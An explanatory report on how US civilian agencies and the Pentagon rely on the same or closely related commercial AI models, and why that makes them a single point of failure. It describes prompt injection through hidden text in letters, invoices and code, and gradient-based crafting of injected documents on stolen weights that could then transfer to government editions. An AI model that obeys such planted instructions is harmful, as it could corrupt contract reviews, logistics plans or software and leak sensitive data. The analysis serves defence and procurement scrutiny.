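# Shared Commercial AI Models in Civilian, Government and Defense Use as a Single Point of Failure

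## How the same AI models came to serve the public, agencies and the military

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. The best-known ones, which run OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, began as products for the general public and businesses. The United States government has adopted them on a large scale since 2025. Civilian agencies buy them at steep discounts, and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) offers several of them to its whole workforce. Vendors often sell these customers a government edition, which may differ from the public version in hosting, settings or training but may still use the same underlying model or a closely related one.

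A model used by the public, agencies and the military is a shared component. Engineers call a component a single point of failure when its failure or compromise affects every system that depends on it. Shared models raise this worry because someone who found a reliable way to mislead one might be able to use the same trick on a tax office and a military headquarters. How serious the worry is depends first on what exactly these customers share.

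### Weights, and how one set serves many customers

Training an AI model is expensive and produces a very large file of numbers, called weights. To run the model, software splits a user's text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers of arithmetic, mostly multiplication by the weights. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If W stands for the weights, the model computes p(next token | text so far; W).

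Training is the search for weights, W, that make the model's predictions useful. After training, W stays fixed until the developer releases a new version. It holds nearly everything particular to the model, including its skills and blind spots, while the code around it is fairly standard. The file containing W is also small for what it cost to produce. Leading developers mostly don't disclose the sizes of their models, but a trillion weights at one byte each would take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

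One model can serve millions of people because its file, W, is easy to copy. A cloud company loads W onto many groups of chips across its data centers, and each question goes to whichever copy is free, whether it comes from a student or a bank. Processing a customer's text does not change W. For a government edition, the vendor can run another copy under stricter security. Agencies can buy Claude directly or reach it through Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026).

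### What a thief gains

An ordinary chatbot user types text and reads the reply. The developer can monitor this traffic and can slow or ban a suspicious account, or patch the weakness it was probing. Someone who copies the model's weights has white-box access, which means they can use the model's internals to develop attacks without the developer being able to observe or intervene.

Suppose an attacker wants the model to give a certain reply, y, whenever it reads a certain document, x. An outsider has to guess at wordings of x and see how the model replies. A thief with the model's weights, W, can calculate log p(y | x; W) exactly, along with its gradient with respect to x, which estimates which replacement for each token would raise the probability of y the most. The thief makes a promising replacement, checks that it helped, and repeats this thousands of times on private hardware. Documents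 made this way often contain gibberish, though attackers can also search for wordings that read naturally. By the time a document reaches a real office, it has already worked against the stolen copy, and the office's logs contain no record of the failed attempts.

Stolen weights alone wouldn't reveal the standing instructions, filters and permissions of the larger system in which an agency runs a model. They also shouldn't contain the agency's files. Google promised that no Pentagon data would train its public models, as Axios reported in *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform*, and OpenAI made the same commitment for its public and commercial models in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). If the companies keep these promises, someone who steals the weights gets a copy of the model to practice attacks on, but not customer data.

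### Prompt injection and attack transfer

Prompt injection is the attack most worth rehearsing against an office assistant. In this attack, a model follows an instruction contained in text or other content that it was given only as data. For example, suppose a town council uses a model to summarize letters from residents. One resident asks for a new park bench and adds, in tiny white print at the foot of the page, that any summary should end with a compliment to the resident's dog. When the clerk asks for a summary, the model reports the request for a bench and compliments the dog.

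It works because the clerk's request and the resident's letter reach the model as one stream of tokens. Training can teach the model to favor the clerk's words, but the right wording in the letter may overcome that learned tendency. The same mechanism could give a supply officer a false delivery date, which would be more serious.

Now suppose the resident sends the same letter to the county, which uses another company's model, and the dog appears in the county's summary too. This is called attack transfer, which means that an attack developed on one model works on another. How often it happens has to be measured by experiment. If the council and the county run the same weights, though, the attacker hardly needs transfer, because the same model given the same letter will tend to produce the same answer. The answers may still differ because of each office's settings and the small element of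 chance in how the software picks tokens.

### Three kinds of shared failure

A shared model can also fail all its users at once without being stolen. The vendor may withdraw it, or the government may fall out with the vendor. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who was talking about supply when he called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Losing a supplier is disruptive, but everyone knows immediately that it has happened, and having a second supplier largely solves the problem.

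The model may also make the same mistake everywhere without any adversary's involvement. Michael has described Pentagon staff using AI to draft, in five hours, reports to Congress that used to take 200, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. If the model gets a budget rule wrong in one draft, it will probably get it wrong in the next office's draft too, and a reviewer who checks the work with the same model may miss the error. The Next Web noted that, as of June 2026, the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates for the platform.

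Theft is the main concern here because it lets an enemy choose the target and timing of a failure. Nobody chooses where a shared mistake does harm, and a cutoff is public from the first day, but a thief can study the model in secret for months before attacking. The developer can't recall the stolen copy, so the remedy is to replace the model or build defenses around it, and both depend on somebody noticing the theft. A second vendor protects less against theft than against a cutoff, because it helps only to the extent that the attack doesn't also work on the second vendor's model.

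### Civilian agencies

Civilian federal agencies got access to these models for almost nothing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies, makes bulk deals with technology companies through a program called OneGov. In August 2025 the GSA (2025) offered agencies ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for businesses, at $1 per agency. Two weeks later the GSA (2025) added a package called Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency. Anthropic also had a OneGov deal for Claude.

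FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reported that, according to a GSA official in May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people across government. Counts of actual users are less complete. OpenAI told FedScoop that it had over 1 million users across federal, state and local government. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, argued in the same article that the year of low prices had already locked users in by habit, because people build up projects in one tool and then hate to move.

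The deals that followed the trial year look more like ordinary commerce.

- **OpenAI.** The GSA announced a 27-month agreement, due to start on October 1, 2026, with half off the price of usage. It is open to state, local and tribal governments too, and OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* adds that the usual license fee of $15 per user per month drops to zero.
- **Google.** The $0.47 offer for Gemini ran out in November 2026 and now lasts until February 28, 2027, its second extension, according to Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.
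- **Anthropic.** A discount of 40% arrived in October 2026. Anthropic counts roughly 500 federal, state and local organizations that use Claude, and reports that usage across federal civilian agencies grew about twentyfold in a year.

Much of what agencies use is the commercial product. In August 2026, OpenAI opened its then-latest GPT-5.6 models to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). Anthropic advertises its government edition as having nearly the same features as the commercial one.

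### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon used to rely more on its own AI models. When the second Trump administration took office, about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, on what James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, called "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. Mazol gave that account at a conference covered in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon replaced those models with GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models for service members, civilian staff and contractors.

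GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. Officials said then that ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok would soon follow. OpenAI announced its part on February 9, 2026, but ChatGPT Mil did not go live until August 31, the same day as Grok for Government (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Claude was never added because the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic over limits on military use. The Next Web placed ChatGPT and Grok on the portal as early as June, but *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez), from the Pentagon's own news service, describes both as new arrivals at the end of August. The military's main AI portal therefore ran on only Google's models for almost nine months.

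All three products handle sensitive but unclassified information. An official told Nextgov/FCW that the Pentagon's ChatGPT is "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model" (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). This could mean that it has its own weights or only that it runs in a separate data center.

The number of users rose quickly, though officials have not always counted the same thing. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* (February 2026) reports more than one million unique users in two months. The total was 1.2 million by late April. By May, 1.3 million users had sent more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). On June 12, Michael claimed in a speech that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day"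 (DefenseScoop, 2026). That is hard to believe, because the May figures work out to about 44 prompts per person since December, or roughly two a week.

Mazol reported on September 22 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil at some point, and that about half a million used it almost every day. Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more than 2 million users in a single week. A weekly count can't exceed the number of people who have ever used the platform, so one of the figures is wrong. Mazol's total is more likely to be the wrong one, because it was already in circulation three weeks earlier, when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cited it in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. A fair guess for late September is that around 2 million people had tried GenAI.mil and perhaps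 a quarter of them used it daily.

### What the models can reach

How much damage a planted instruction could do depends on what the model reads and what it can then do. CDO Magazine reports that GenAI.mil offers file uploads, answers that draw on the user's own documents, and web access, each of which can expose the model to text written by outsiders. In June 2026 the Pentagon also moved its search tool for more than 50,000 defense policy documents onto the platform, according to its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026).

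The output is mostly paperwork. The Department of War's launch release for ChatGPT Mil describes document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Officials told Nextgov/FCW that they don't want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. A misled model there would more likely corrupt a contract review or a transport plan than a strike. That limits the harm, though corrupted logistics would still be serious.

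GenAI.mil has agents, and the documented ones were built with Gemini. An agent is a model that carries out a task over several steps, often using other software, with little supervision. In April 2026 a Pentagon official said that staff had built 100,000 of them (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026), and by June the CDAO was speaking of "hundreds of thousands". Gemini was the only model on the portal in the spring, and staff built their agents with its Agent Designer tool. The Next Web describes these agents as semi-autonomous helpers that draft after-action reports, analyze operational data and review images. The ChatGPT Mil release does not mention agents. It lists chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (chatbots that a user sets up for a particular job), and says more features will follow.

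The number of agents is a poor measure of how powerful they are. An agent an office worker builds in an afternoon may be just a saved set of instructions and a few attached files. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said in September that the department was still looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents, Harper reported.

Some civilian users also rely on these models to write and repair software. According to Anthropic, Utah gave its programming agent, Claude Code, to 34 developers in ten state agencies, and a security specialist at a major agency used Claude to find and patch bugs in critical financial systems. A programming agent reads other people's code and writes its own. If it obeyed an instruction hidden in the code it was reading, it could introduce a flaw into working software, and the flaw would remain after the conversation ended.

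### Classified networks

Commercial models also reached the military's secret networks. The first was Claude, inside Maven, Palantir's set of military data and targeting tools. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon cleared eight other firms to put their AI on networks for data classified secret and above: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and a startup named Reflection. Several of these mainly supply chips or cloud computing rather than rival models, and the announcement gave no start dates, as Breaking Defense pointed out.

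*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, as of September, the department expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. It also reports early use of frontier models tuned for the military. Mazol said the same month that frontier models would spread to the secret network, the top-secret network and the even more restricted special access programs. The number of people using each model on these classified systems is not public.

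### Other governments

The same pattern appears outside the United States. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that Britain's Ministry of Justice would give 2,500 staff ChatGPT Enterprise, the same business product that US agencies buy. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the Paris company Mistral AI that gives French forces access to its models on infrastructure under French control. Using a domestic supplier protects France against a foreign cutoff, but it does less to keep the military and the public from relying on the same models, because Mistral also sells its models to businesses and runs a public chatbot.

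## How much government editions share with the public versions

Vendors and officials describe government editions as "custom", "tailored" or "specialized", which could mean anything from a new login page to a new model. How useful the public version's stolen weights are against an agency's model depends on how closely the two match, which can range from perfectly to almost not at all.

### Five degrees of separation

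An agency shares the most with the public version when it uses the same weights on the same servers as other customers, as it does with an ordinary business account. The Air Force Research Laboratory and Los Alamos National Laboratory both had ChatGPT Enterprise by January 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025). Someone who stole the public weights would have the same model as such an agency, but an attack that had worked on the stolen copy might still fail against the agency. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest whose organizers reran 2,679 successful attacks and found that many did not work reliably even on the same model. The thief could test attacks repeatedly on the stolen copy and keep only those that work every time.

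An agency can also run the same weights in a government cloud with stricter security. This protects the agency's files and conversations, but not the identical weights in the vendor's commercial data centers. Anyone who stole those weights would have an exact copy of the agency's model. The thief could then attack the agency's model without access to its network, because a prompt injection can arrive in an ordinary email or invoice.

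A vendor may keep the same weights but use different instructions and filters. The instructions are text that the model reads before every conversation. The filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and may block them. Because the model's reply depends on the instructions as well as the document and the weights, a thief who knows the weights still has to guess the instructions. A filter might also catch a document that would have fooled the model alone. Attacks would fail more often, though the thief could still test each one under many plausible versions of the instructions.

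Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. The vendor starts with the public weights, W, and continues training on selected material, such as military documents, to produce new weights, W + Δ. Someone who stole the public weights would then have the model that the agency's version was built from, which would be useful against the agency's version only to the extent that the two share weaknesses.

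A government edition is most separate from the public version when it is trained separately, starting from random numbers, and so never contains W. The thief would then hold a different model, and attacks that work on it might not work on the government edition. But two separately trained models from one company may have learned from much of the same data, or one may have learned from the other's answers. A model's lineage includes these influences as well as its base model.

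The table gives the most likely position of six editions. Developers have published little about some of them.

| Edition | Most likely position | What the developer has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | Same weights, in a cloud that the agency controls | Any differences in instructions or filters |
| Claude for Government | Same weights in a government cloud | Any differences in instructions or filters |
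| Claude Gov | Further training of a Claude model | Which model, and at what stage of its training the two diverged |
| ChatGPT Mil | Unclear: anywhere from the same weights to further training | The base model, and whether OpenAI trained it further |
| Gemini for Government | Unclear, but probably the same weights or close to it | What Google specialized |
| Grok for Government | Unclear | The base model, any further training, and the filters |

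### Same weights in a government cloud

ChatGPT Gov is the simplest case because OpenAI named the model. When OpenAI launched the edition in January 2025, it listed GPT-4o, then its public flagship, among the features. Agencies could run ChatGPT Gov in their own Microsoft Azure commercial or government cloud, which gave them control over security and privacy. But anyone who had stolen GPT-4o would also have had the model used in ChatGPT Gov. OpenAI's later bulk deals with civilian agencies have centered on ChatGPT Enterprise, which is even closer to the public product.

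Anthropic's edition for civilian agencies, Claude for Government, runs on Google's Vertex AI cloud service. The environment has a FedRAMP High authorization, the top level in the US program that assesses cloud services for federal agencies. According to Anthropic's *Model availability in Claude for Government*, new models typically arrive on the day of their commercial release or within one to two days, depending on when Google starts serving them. Each new model inherits the existing authorization without a separate audit.

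This timing is good evidence that the weights are the same. Anthropic could in principle train a modified government model ahead of time and release both together, but then the date would depend on Anthropic's training schedule as well as on Google's hosting. The models also have the same names, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The edition lacks some features of the commercial plans, according to Anthropic's *Public Sector FAQs*, and doesn't include the programming agent Claude Code, but those differences are in the software around the model.

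A thief would still need the right version, because each update replaces the whole Claude model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An agency that updates slowly may therefore run an older model than the public uses. Delivering new models to agencies quickly removes this accidental protection, because anyone who steals the newest public model will have the newest government model within days.

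### The Pentagon's 30-day target

The Pentagon wants new models quickly too. In the Department of War (2026) memorandum on AI strategy, dated January 9, Secretary Pete Hegseth directs the department's AI office to set a schedule with vendors for deploying the latest models "within 30 days of public release". The memorandum does not impose a deadline on vendors, but it makes the schedule "a primary procurement criterion", so a slow vendor could lose future contracts.

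The target suggests that the Pentagon expects to get adapted versions of public models. The 30 days start at a model's public release. A month is enough to copy the weights into a secure data center, adjust the filters and perhaps do some further training, but training a frontier model from scratch takes months. A vendor could meet the target with a separately trained military model only by building it alongside the public one, at enormous cost.

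In practice, deployment may take longer than the 30-day target. ChatGPT took more than six months to go live on GenAI.mil after its announcement, although adding a new vendor is slower than updating an existing one. Still, the policy discourages vendors from making the military's copy different from the public version, because they have to fit any changes into the same 30 days as moving and testing the model, and repeat the work for every release.

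### Claude Gov

Claude Gov, which is for national security agencies, is a different product from Claude for Government. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. The court's order describes a 2025 agreement to supply all three branches of government as covering Claude Gov, but Anthropic's FAQ lists the corresponding $1 offer only for Claude for Government, so the order probably names the wrong product.

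Anthropic introduced Claude Gov as a "custom set" of models that "refuse less" when working with classified information. It also advertised better command of important languages and understanding of intelligence documents and cybersecurity data. These differences in behavior don't show that Anthropic trained a separate base model.

Refusals are among the easier behaviors to change. Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pretraining on a huge amount of text gives it most of its knowledge and ability, and a shorter second stage teaches it to hold a conversation and turn down harmful requests. A vendor can repeat or extend the second stage to make the model refuse less while keeping nearly everything else intact. Without changing the weights, it can also tell the model in standing instructions that the users have clearance, or turn off a filter that was blocking their requests. More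 training on the same base could also improve language skills.

A difference in what two editions refuse may not mean that they run different models. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the general commercial model of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to "enable use of the model" for the agency's mission, according to the court. The order doesn't describe the fix, but the wording suggests that the CDC kept the same model under different settings.

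Better evidence about Claude Gov comes from Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) mentions "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) adds that Claude Gov models are "trained for superior handling of classified materials". These statements indicate that Anthropic further trained a Claude model. They don't identify which one, or whether Anthropic started from the finished public model or from an earlier copy that had only been through pretraining. Someone who stole the public weights would have the model Claude Gov was built from in the first case, and a different model with the same pretraining in the second.

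Anthropic limits access to Claude Gov to customers in classified environments, so the exact weights may be exclusive to government. However, they share an origin with a public model hosted in commercial data centers.

Claude Gov also has weaker filters in one respect. The commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that records risk scores and can't block anything. Anthropic can't see those scores or the Pentagon's prompts. An attack developed on bare weights would therefore face one fewer obstacle in Claude Gov than in the commercial version, unless the Pentagon or its contractors have added their own filters.

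### The assistants on GenAI.mil

There is much less evidence about the Pentagon's three main assistants. When OpenAI announced its product for GenAI.mil, it promised a "custom version of ChatGPT" with safeguards "at the model and platform level". Safeguards in the model usually come from training, but OpenAI's public models have those too, so the phrase doesn't show that the military's copy got extra training. MeriTalk calls ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government "military-specific versions" of the commercial products, but that doesn't show extra training either.

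OpenAI has disclosed more about its separate work on classified networks. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI says it runs its own safety software there, including filters it can update, and doesn't supply models without safety training. This suggests that at least the filters differ from the public version's, but it's unclear whether the weights do. These details may not apply to ChatGPT Mil, which handles unclassified work.

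Officials have said even less about Gemini for Government. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* calls it "a specialized version" of Gemini but doesn't explain what Google specialized. Google sells civilian agencies a package with the same name at a token price, so building a separate model for it would make little commercial sense. The best guess is therefore that Gemini for Government uses the same weights as the public version, or very similar ones.

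SecureWorld (2026) lists three reasoning modes in Grok for Government, along with projects that persist between sessions and "playbooks" that store an office's know-how. A vendor can add all of these without changing the model's weights. Playbooks and projects are mostly saved text, and a reasoning mode may only set how long the model works on an answer.

Security approval doesn't show how much a government edition shares with the public version. The Pentagon has accredited ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government at Impact Level 5, its cloud security level for controlled unclassified information. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* (2026) points out that this approval concerns the environment and the information that the tools may handle. Either an exact copy of the public model or a model built from scratch could therefore qualify.

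### Whether weaknesses survive further training

Experiments suggest that further training removes some of a model's existing weaknesses. If it removed all of them, Claude Gov would be fairly safe from a thief who had only the public model's weights.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, studied an attacker who has a base model's weights but cannot even query the further-trained version. A thief who has stolen the weights and wants to attack a closed military network is in roughly that position. The researchers tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. They built jailbreaks on several base models and tried them on five further-trained variants of each. In every setting, jailbreaks built on a variant's own base model worked significantly better than those built on an unrelated one.

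There is a simple mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose a document x gets the stolen model to give the reply y. For small changes to the weights,

log p(y | x; W + Δ) ≈ log p(y | x; W) + Δ · g,

where g is the gradient of log p(y | x; W) with respect to the weights. The last term measures how much the extra training happens to work against this particular attack. Training on supply manuals has no special reason to do so, and the attack may survive. Training on examples of attacks pushes directly against it. The approximation gets worse as Δ grows, so heavy retraining is harder to predict.

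*Antares-Smaug* (2026) gives figures that fit this picture. The study tested injected text on an openly released model named Laya and on further-trained versions of it. Averaged over five families of attack, the success rates were:

- 55.8% on the released model
- 31.2% on one further-trained version, and 29.5% on a second run of the same training recipe
- 21.6% on a version with multilingual training
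- 2.7% on a version whose training also included injection examples

Ordinary further training cut the attacks' success rate by roughly half, but an attacker who can send many documents would still succeed often. The attacks that still worked tended to be ones that had worked on the released model. Adding injection examples to the training nearly eliminated successful attacks, although the researchers trained that version only once, and an attacker who knew about the training might design a new attack. The content of the further training therefore seems to matter more than whether it took place. Anthropic has published that Claude Gov's training covered classified documents, languages and cybersecurity analysis. It is unknown whether the training also included attacks built on the public model.

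Weaknesses can survive even when training gives a model a different job. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) tested OpenVLA, which controls a robot arm and was built from Prismatic-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers designed image patches to mislead Prismatic-7B and put them in the robot's view. OpenVLA normally completed 68.75% of its tasks. Random patches, which only obstruct the view, lowered this to about 49%, while patches designed on Prismatic-7B lowered it to between 33% and 41%, depending on the method. Patches designed on a model that shared only some components with OpenVLA lowered it to 44% to 45%, and patches from an unrelated model had little more effect than random ones.

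These experiments used open models much smaller than the ones agencies buy, and two of the three didn't involve prompt injection. A frontier developer's further training may also be more thorough than a research team's. The figures therefore can't predict how often attacks would succeed against Claude Gov, but in all three studies, weaknesses carried over from a base model to the models built from it.

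Even models that the same developer trains separately may share vulnerabilities. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested attacks built on a small Qwen model against larger Qwen models, which can't have the same weights because they are different sizes. The attacks succeeded 22% to 36% of the time, compared with 48% to 61% on the small model, and largely failed on models from other families.

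### What an agency would have to ask

An agency that wants to know where its edition sits would have to put specific questions to the vendor. "Is this a custom model?" is a poor one, because the vendor can truthfully answer yes in almost every case. These would be more useful:

- Is our file of weights identical to the file behind any public model, and if so, which one? The vendor can answer by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. Identical files have identical hashes, and a hash doesn't reveal the weights. Different hashes prove less, because vendors often compress weights to suit particular chips, and this changes the file while barely changing the model.
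- If the weights differ, which model did the further training start from, and had that model already been through safety training?
- Did the further training include attacks built on the public version?
- Which instructions and filters surround our copy, who runs them, and can they block an attack or only record it?
- When the public version changes, how soon does ours follow?
- How often do attacks built on the public version succeed against ours?

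The agency can roughly check for a shared base model itself by comparing token counts. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, the units into which it splits text, and cloud services usually report the number of tokens for billing. If the government edition and the public version give different counts for the same document, after allowing for any standing instructions, they probably have different base models. Equal counts are only weak evidence of a shared base model, because developers reuse vocabularies.

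The most useful measure of overlap would be how often attacks developed on the public version also work on the government edition. The vendor is in the best position to measure this because it has both sets of weights. It can develop attacks on the public model, as someone who had stolen its weights would, run them against the government edition with its real instructions and filters, and report how many work. An agency could ask for this test again with each new release, since a result for one version may not hold for the next.

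## The case that a shared model is a single point of failure

If an agency's AI model is the public model or a close relative of it, a spy who wants to mislead the agency can start by stealing the public one. The case for calling a shared model a single point of failure has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A capable attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service, can steal a leading model's weights.
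2. The thief can then search the stolen copy for weaknesses without anyone watching.
3. Many of those weaknesses also exist in the copies that agencies run, and they persist there.
4. Those copies handle sensitive data or take actions, and outsiders can get text in front of them.
5. Therefore one theft exposes many agencies at once.

Premise 2 is the best supported, because anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines. Premise 1 has strong expert support, although nobody can say how likely a theft is in a given year. Premise 3 holds fully for agencies that run the public weights and less well for heavily retrained editions. Premise 4 is the weakest, because agencies have published little about what their models can do without a person's approval, though they have published a fair amount about what the models read.

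### How someone could steal the weights

RAND, a research organization with long ties to US national security, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies about protecting model weights. Its report (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways an attacker could get the weights, in nine categories. Some are routine, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password or attacking outdated software. Others suit spies better, such as bribing staff, going through a supplier, or reading the faint signals that computers give off. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets.

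A strong defense against one route of theft doesn't make up for a gap in another. Excellent encryption on the main servers won't help if a less secure copy sits elsewhere, so RAND urged developers to keep every copy on a small number of closely watched systems. Selling to government makes that harder, because each new data center or classified network that hosts the model needs its own copy. The government's copies may well be among the best guarded, but a thief can go after whichever copy is easiest to steal. Hosting companies are also a risk. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that corporate spies at Amazon or Google could extract Claude's weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their own business. Others dispute this.

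The size of the model file helps the defender. If hardware limits data leaving the storage system to one megabit per second, for example, copying a terabyte takes about three months. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some considered very effective and others useless and ruinous for legitimate work. A vendor that supplies government data centers must also transfer the whole file occasionally and guard the route it uses.

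RAND grouped defenses into five levels, according to the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, basic access controls |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
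| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

In 2024, RAND called level 5 "currently not possible" and estimated that the missing measures could take around five years to develop and deploy. Its experts agreed on the lower levels but disagreed sharply on the upper ones. Some thought level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

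### Where the developers stand in 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to state-backed hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the newspaper's account of security reviews of the two companies. Two people familiar with the matter placed both at or just below RAND's level 3, a rating also given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). The sources are anonymous, but their rating is consistent with *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from earlier in the year that put frontier AI companies at about level 3. The reported ratings don't cover Google, GenAI.mil's first supplier.

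Level 3 falls short of what the companies have called desirable. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections aimed at preventing the theft of weights, and its policy at the time promised a later standard that would keep out state-level thieves. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review of developers' plans, found that promise not credible without more of a plan, and noted that Google DeepMind had planned only as far as level 4. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and according to Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version names level 4 in its recommendation to the industry. If the December reports are right, Anthropic is at least one level short of that. Both companies are trying to improve, and they have hired people from US intelligence to help counter state espionage, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire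 from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

Foreign interest in these models is well documented. A joint advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) accuses six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which doesn't require the weights, so the advisory is evidence of a motive to steal the weights but not that anyone has stolen them. Distillation may even weaken the commercial motive for theft, because a company can use it to get some of the improvement it wants in its own product. An intelligence service has more use for an exact copy, because it could rehearse attacks on it.

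Outsiders have already gained unauthorized use of a leading model, which is much easier than getting its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's systems and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes because the models, unlike a stolen copy, were still running on systems it controlled. It found that nobody had taken weights.

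None of these accounts describes a completed theft of weights from OpenAI or Anthropic, but such a theft could have gone unreported. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed believed that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

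### Searching the copy, and the thief's deadline

To run a stolen model, a thief also needs enough chips and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how its layers fit together. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought a thief might be able to infer it from them. RAND cited an estimate that running the models of 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so testing a million documents of 2,000 tokens each would cost less than $10,000. Using gradients to improve the documents costs several times more, and newer models may cost more to run, but a state could easily afford it.

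Time is a bigger constraint. Developers release new models several times a year, and the Pentagon wants them within 30 days. If a thief spends three months perfecting an attack, the target agency may have replaced the model by then. Some weaknesses will survive in the replacement, especially if the developer made it by training the old model further, and an agency that updates slowly gives the thief more time. Still, a stolen model is most useful in its first months, so a patient intelligence service would want to stay inside the developer's network and copy each new version.

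The search also helps an attacker only if the agency's copy resembles the stolen one. Claude for Government probably has the same weights as the public model, so premise 3 needs little further support in that case. The premise is less well supported for Claude Gov, because further training can remove some weaknesses, especially if it includes examples of attacks. How far weaknesses extend to other companies' models is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

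### From a weakness to damage

To exploit a weakness in an agency's model, an attacker has to get text to the model. This is easy at many offices, because their job is to read what outsiders send. Applicants send résumés, contractors send invoices, and members of the public send comments on proposed rules. Classified networks are harder to reach, but intelligence analysts study documents written by foreign governments, and one of those governments could write a document intended for the analysts' model.

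The simplest thing the text can do is slant the model's answer, for example by making a summary leave out a contractor's history of late deliveries. An official who knows the contractor might notice. Stealing data is harder because the model must be able both to read the data and to send it somewhere, such as by visiting a web address. An agency can prevent the model from sending data out by cutting off its contact with the outside world, whatever weaknesses the model has.

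GenAI.mil offers web access and hosts many agents, but little public information exists about what those agents can do without approval. The available evidence therefore gives more reason to fear many corrupted documents than many emptied databases.

To reach several agencies, the attacker needs a different document for each, because an invoice that suits a supply office would look odd at a hospital. But the wording that makes the model obey is the hardest part to find, and the attacker can often reuse it with a new cover story and a new instruction. A single theft could therefore endanger many offices, though the attack wouldn't work everywhere, because the offices have different instructions, filters and permissions.

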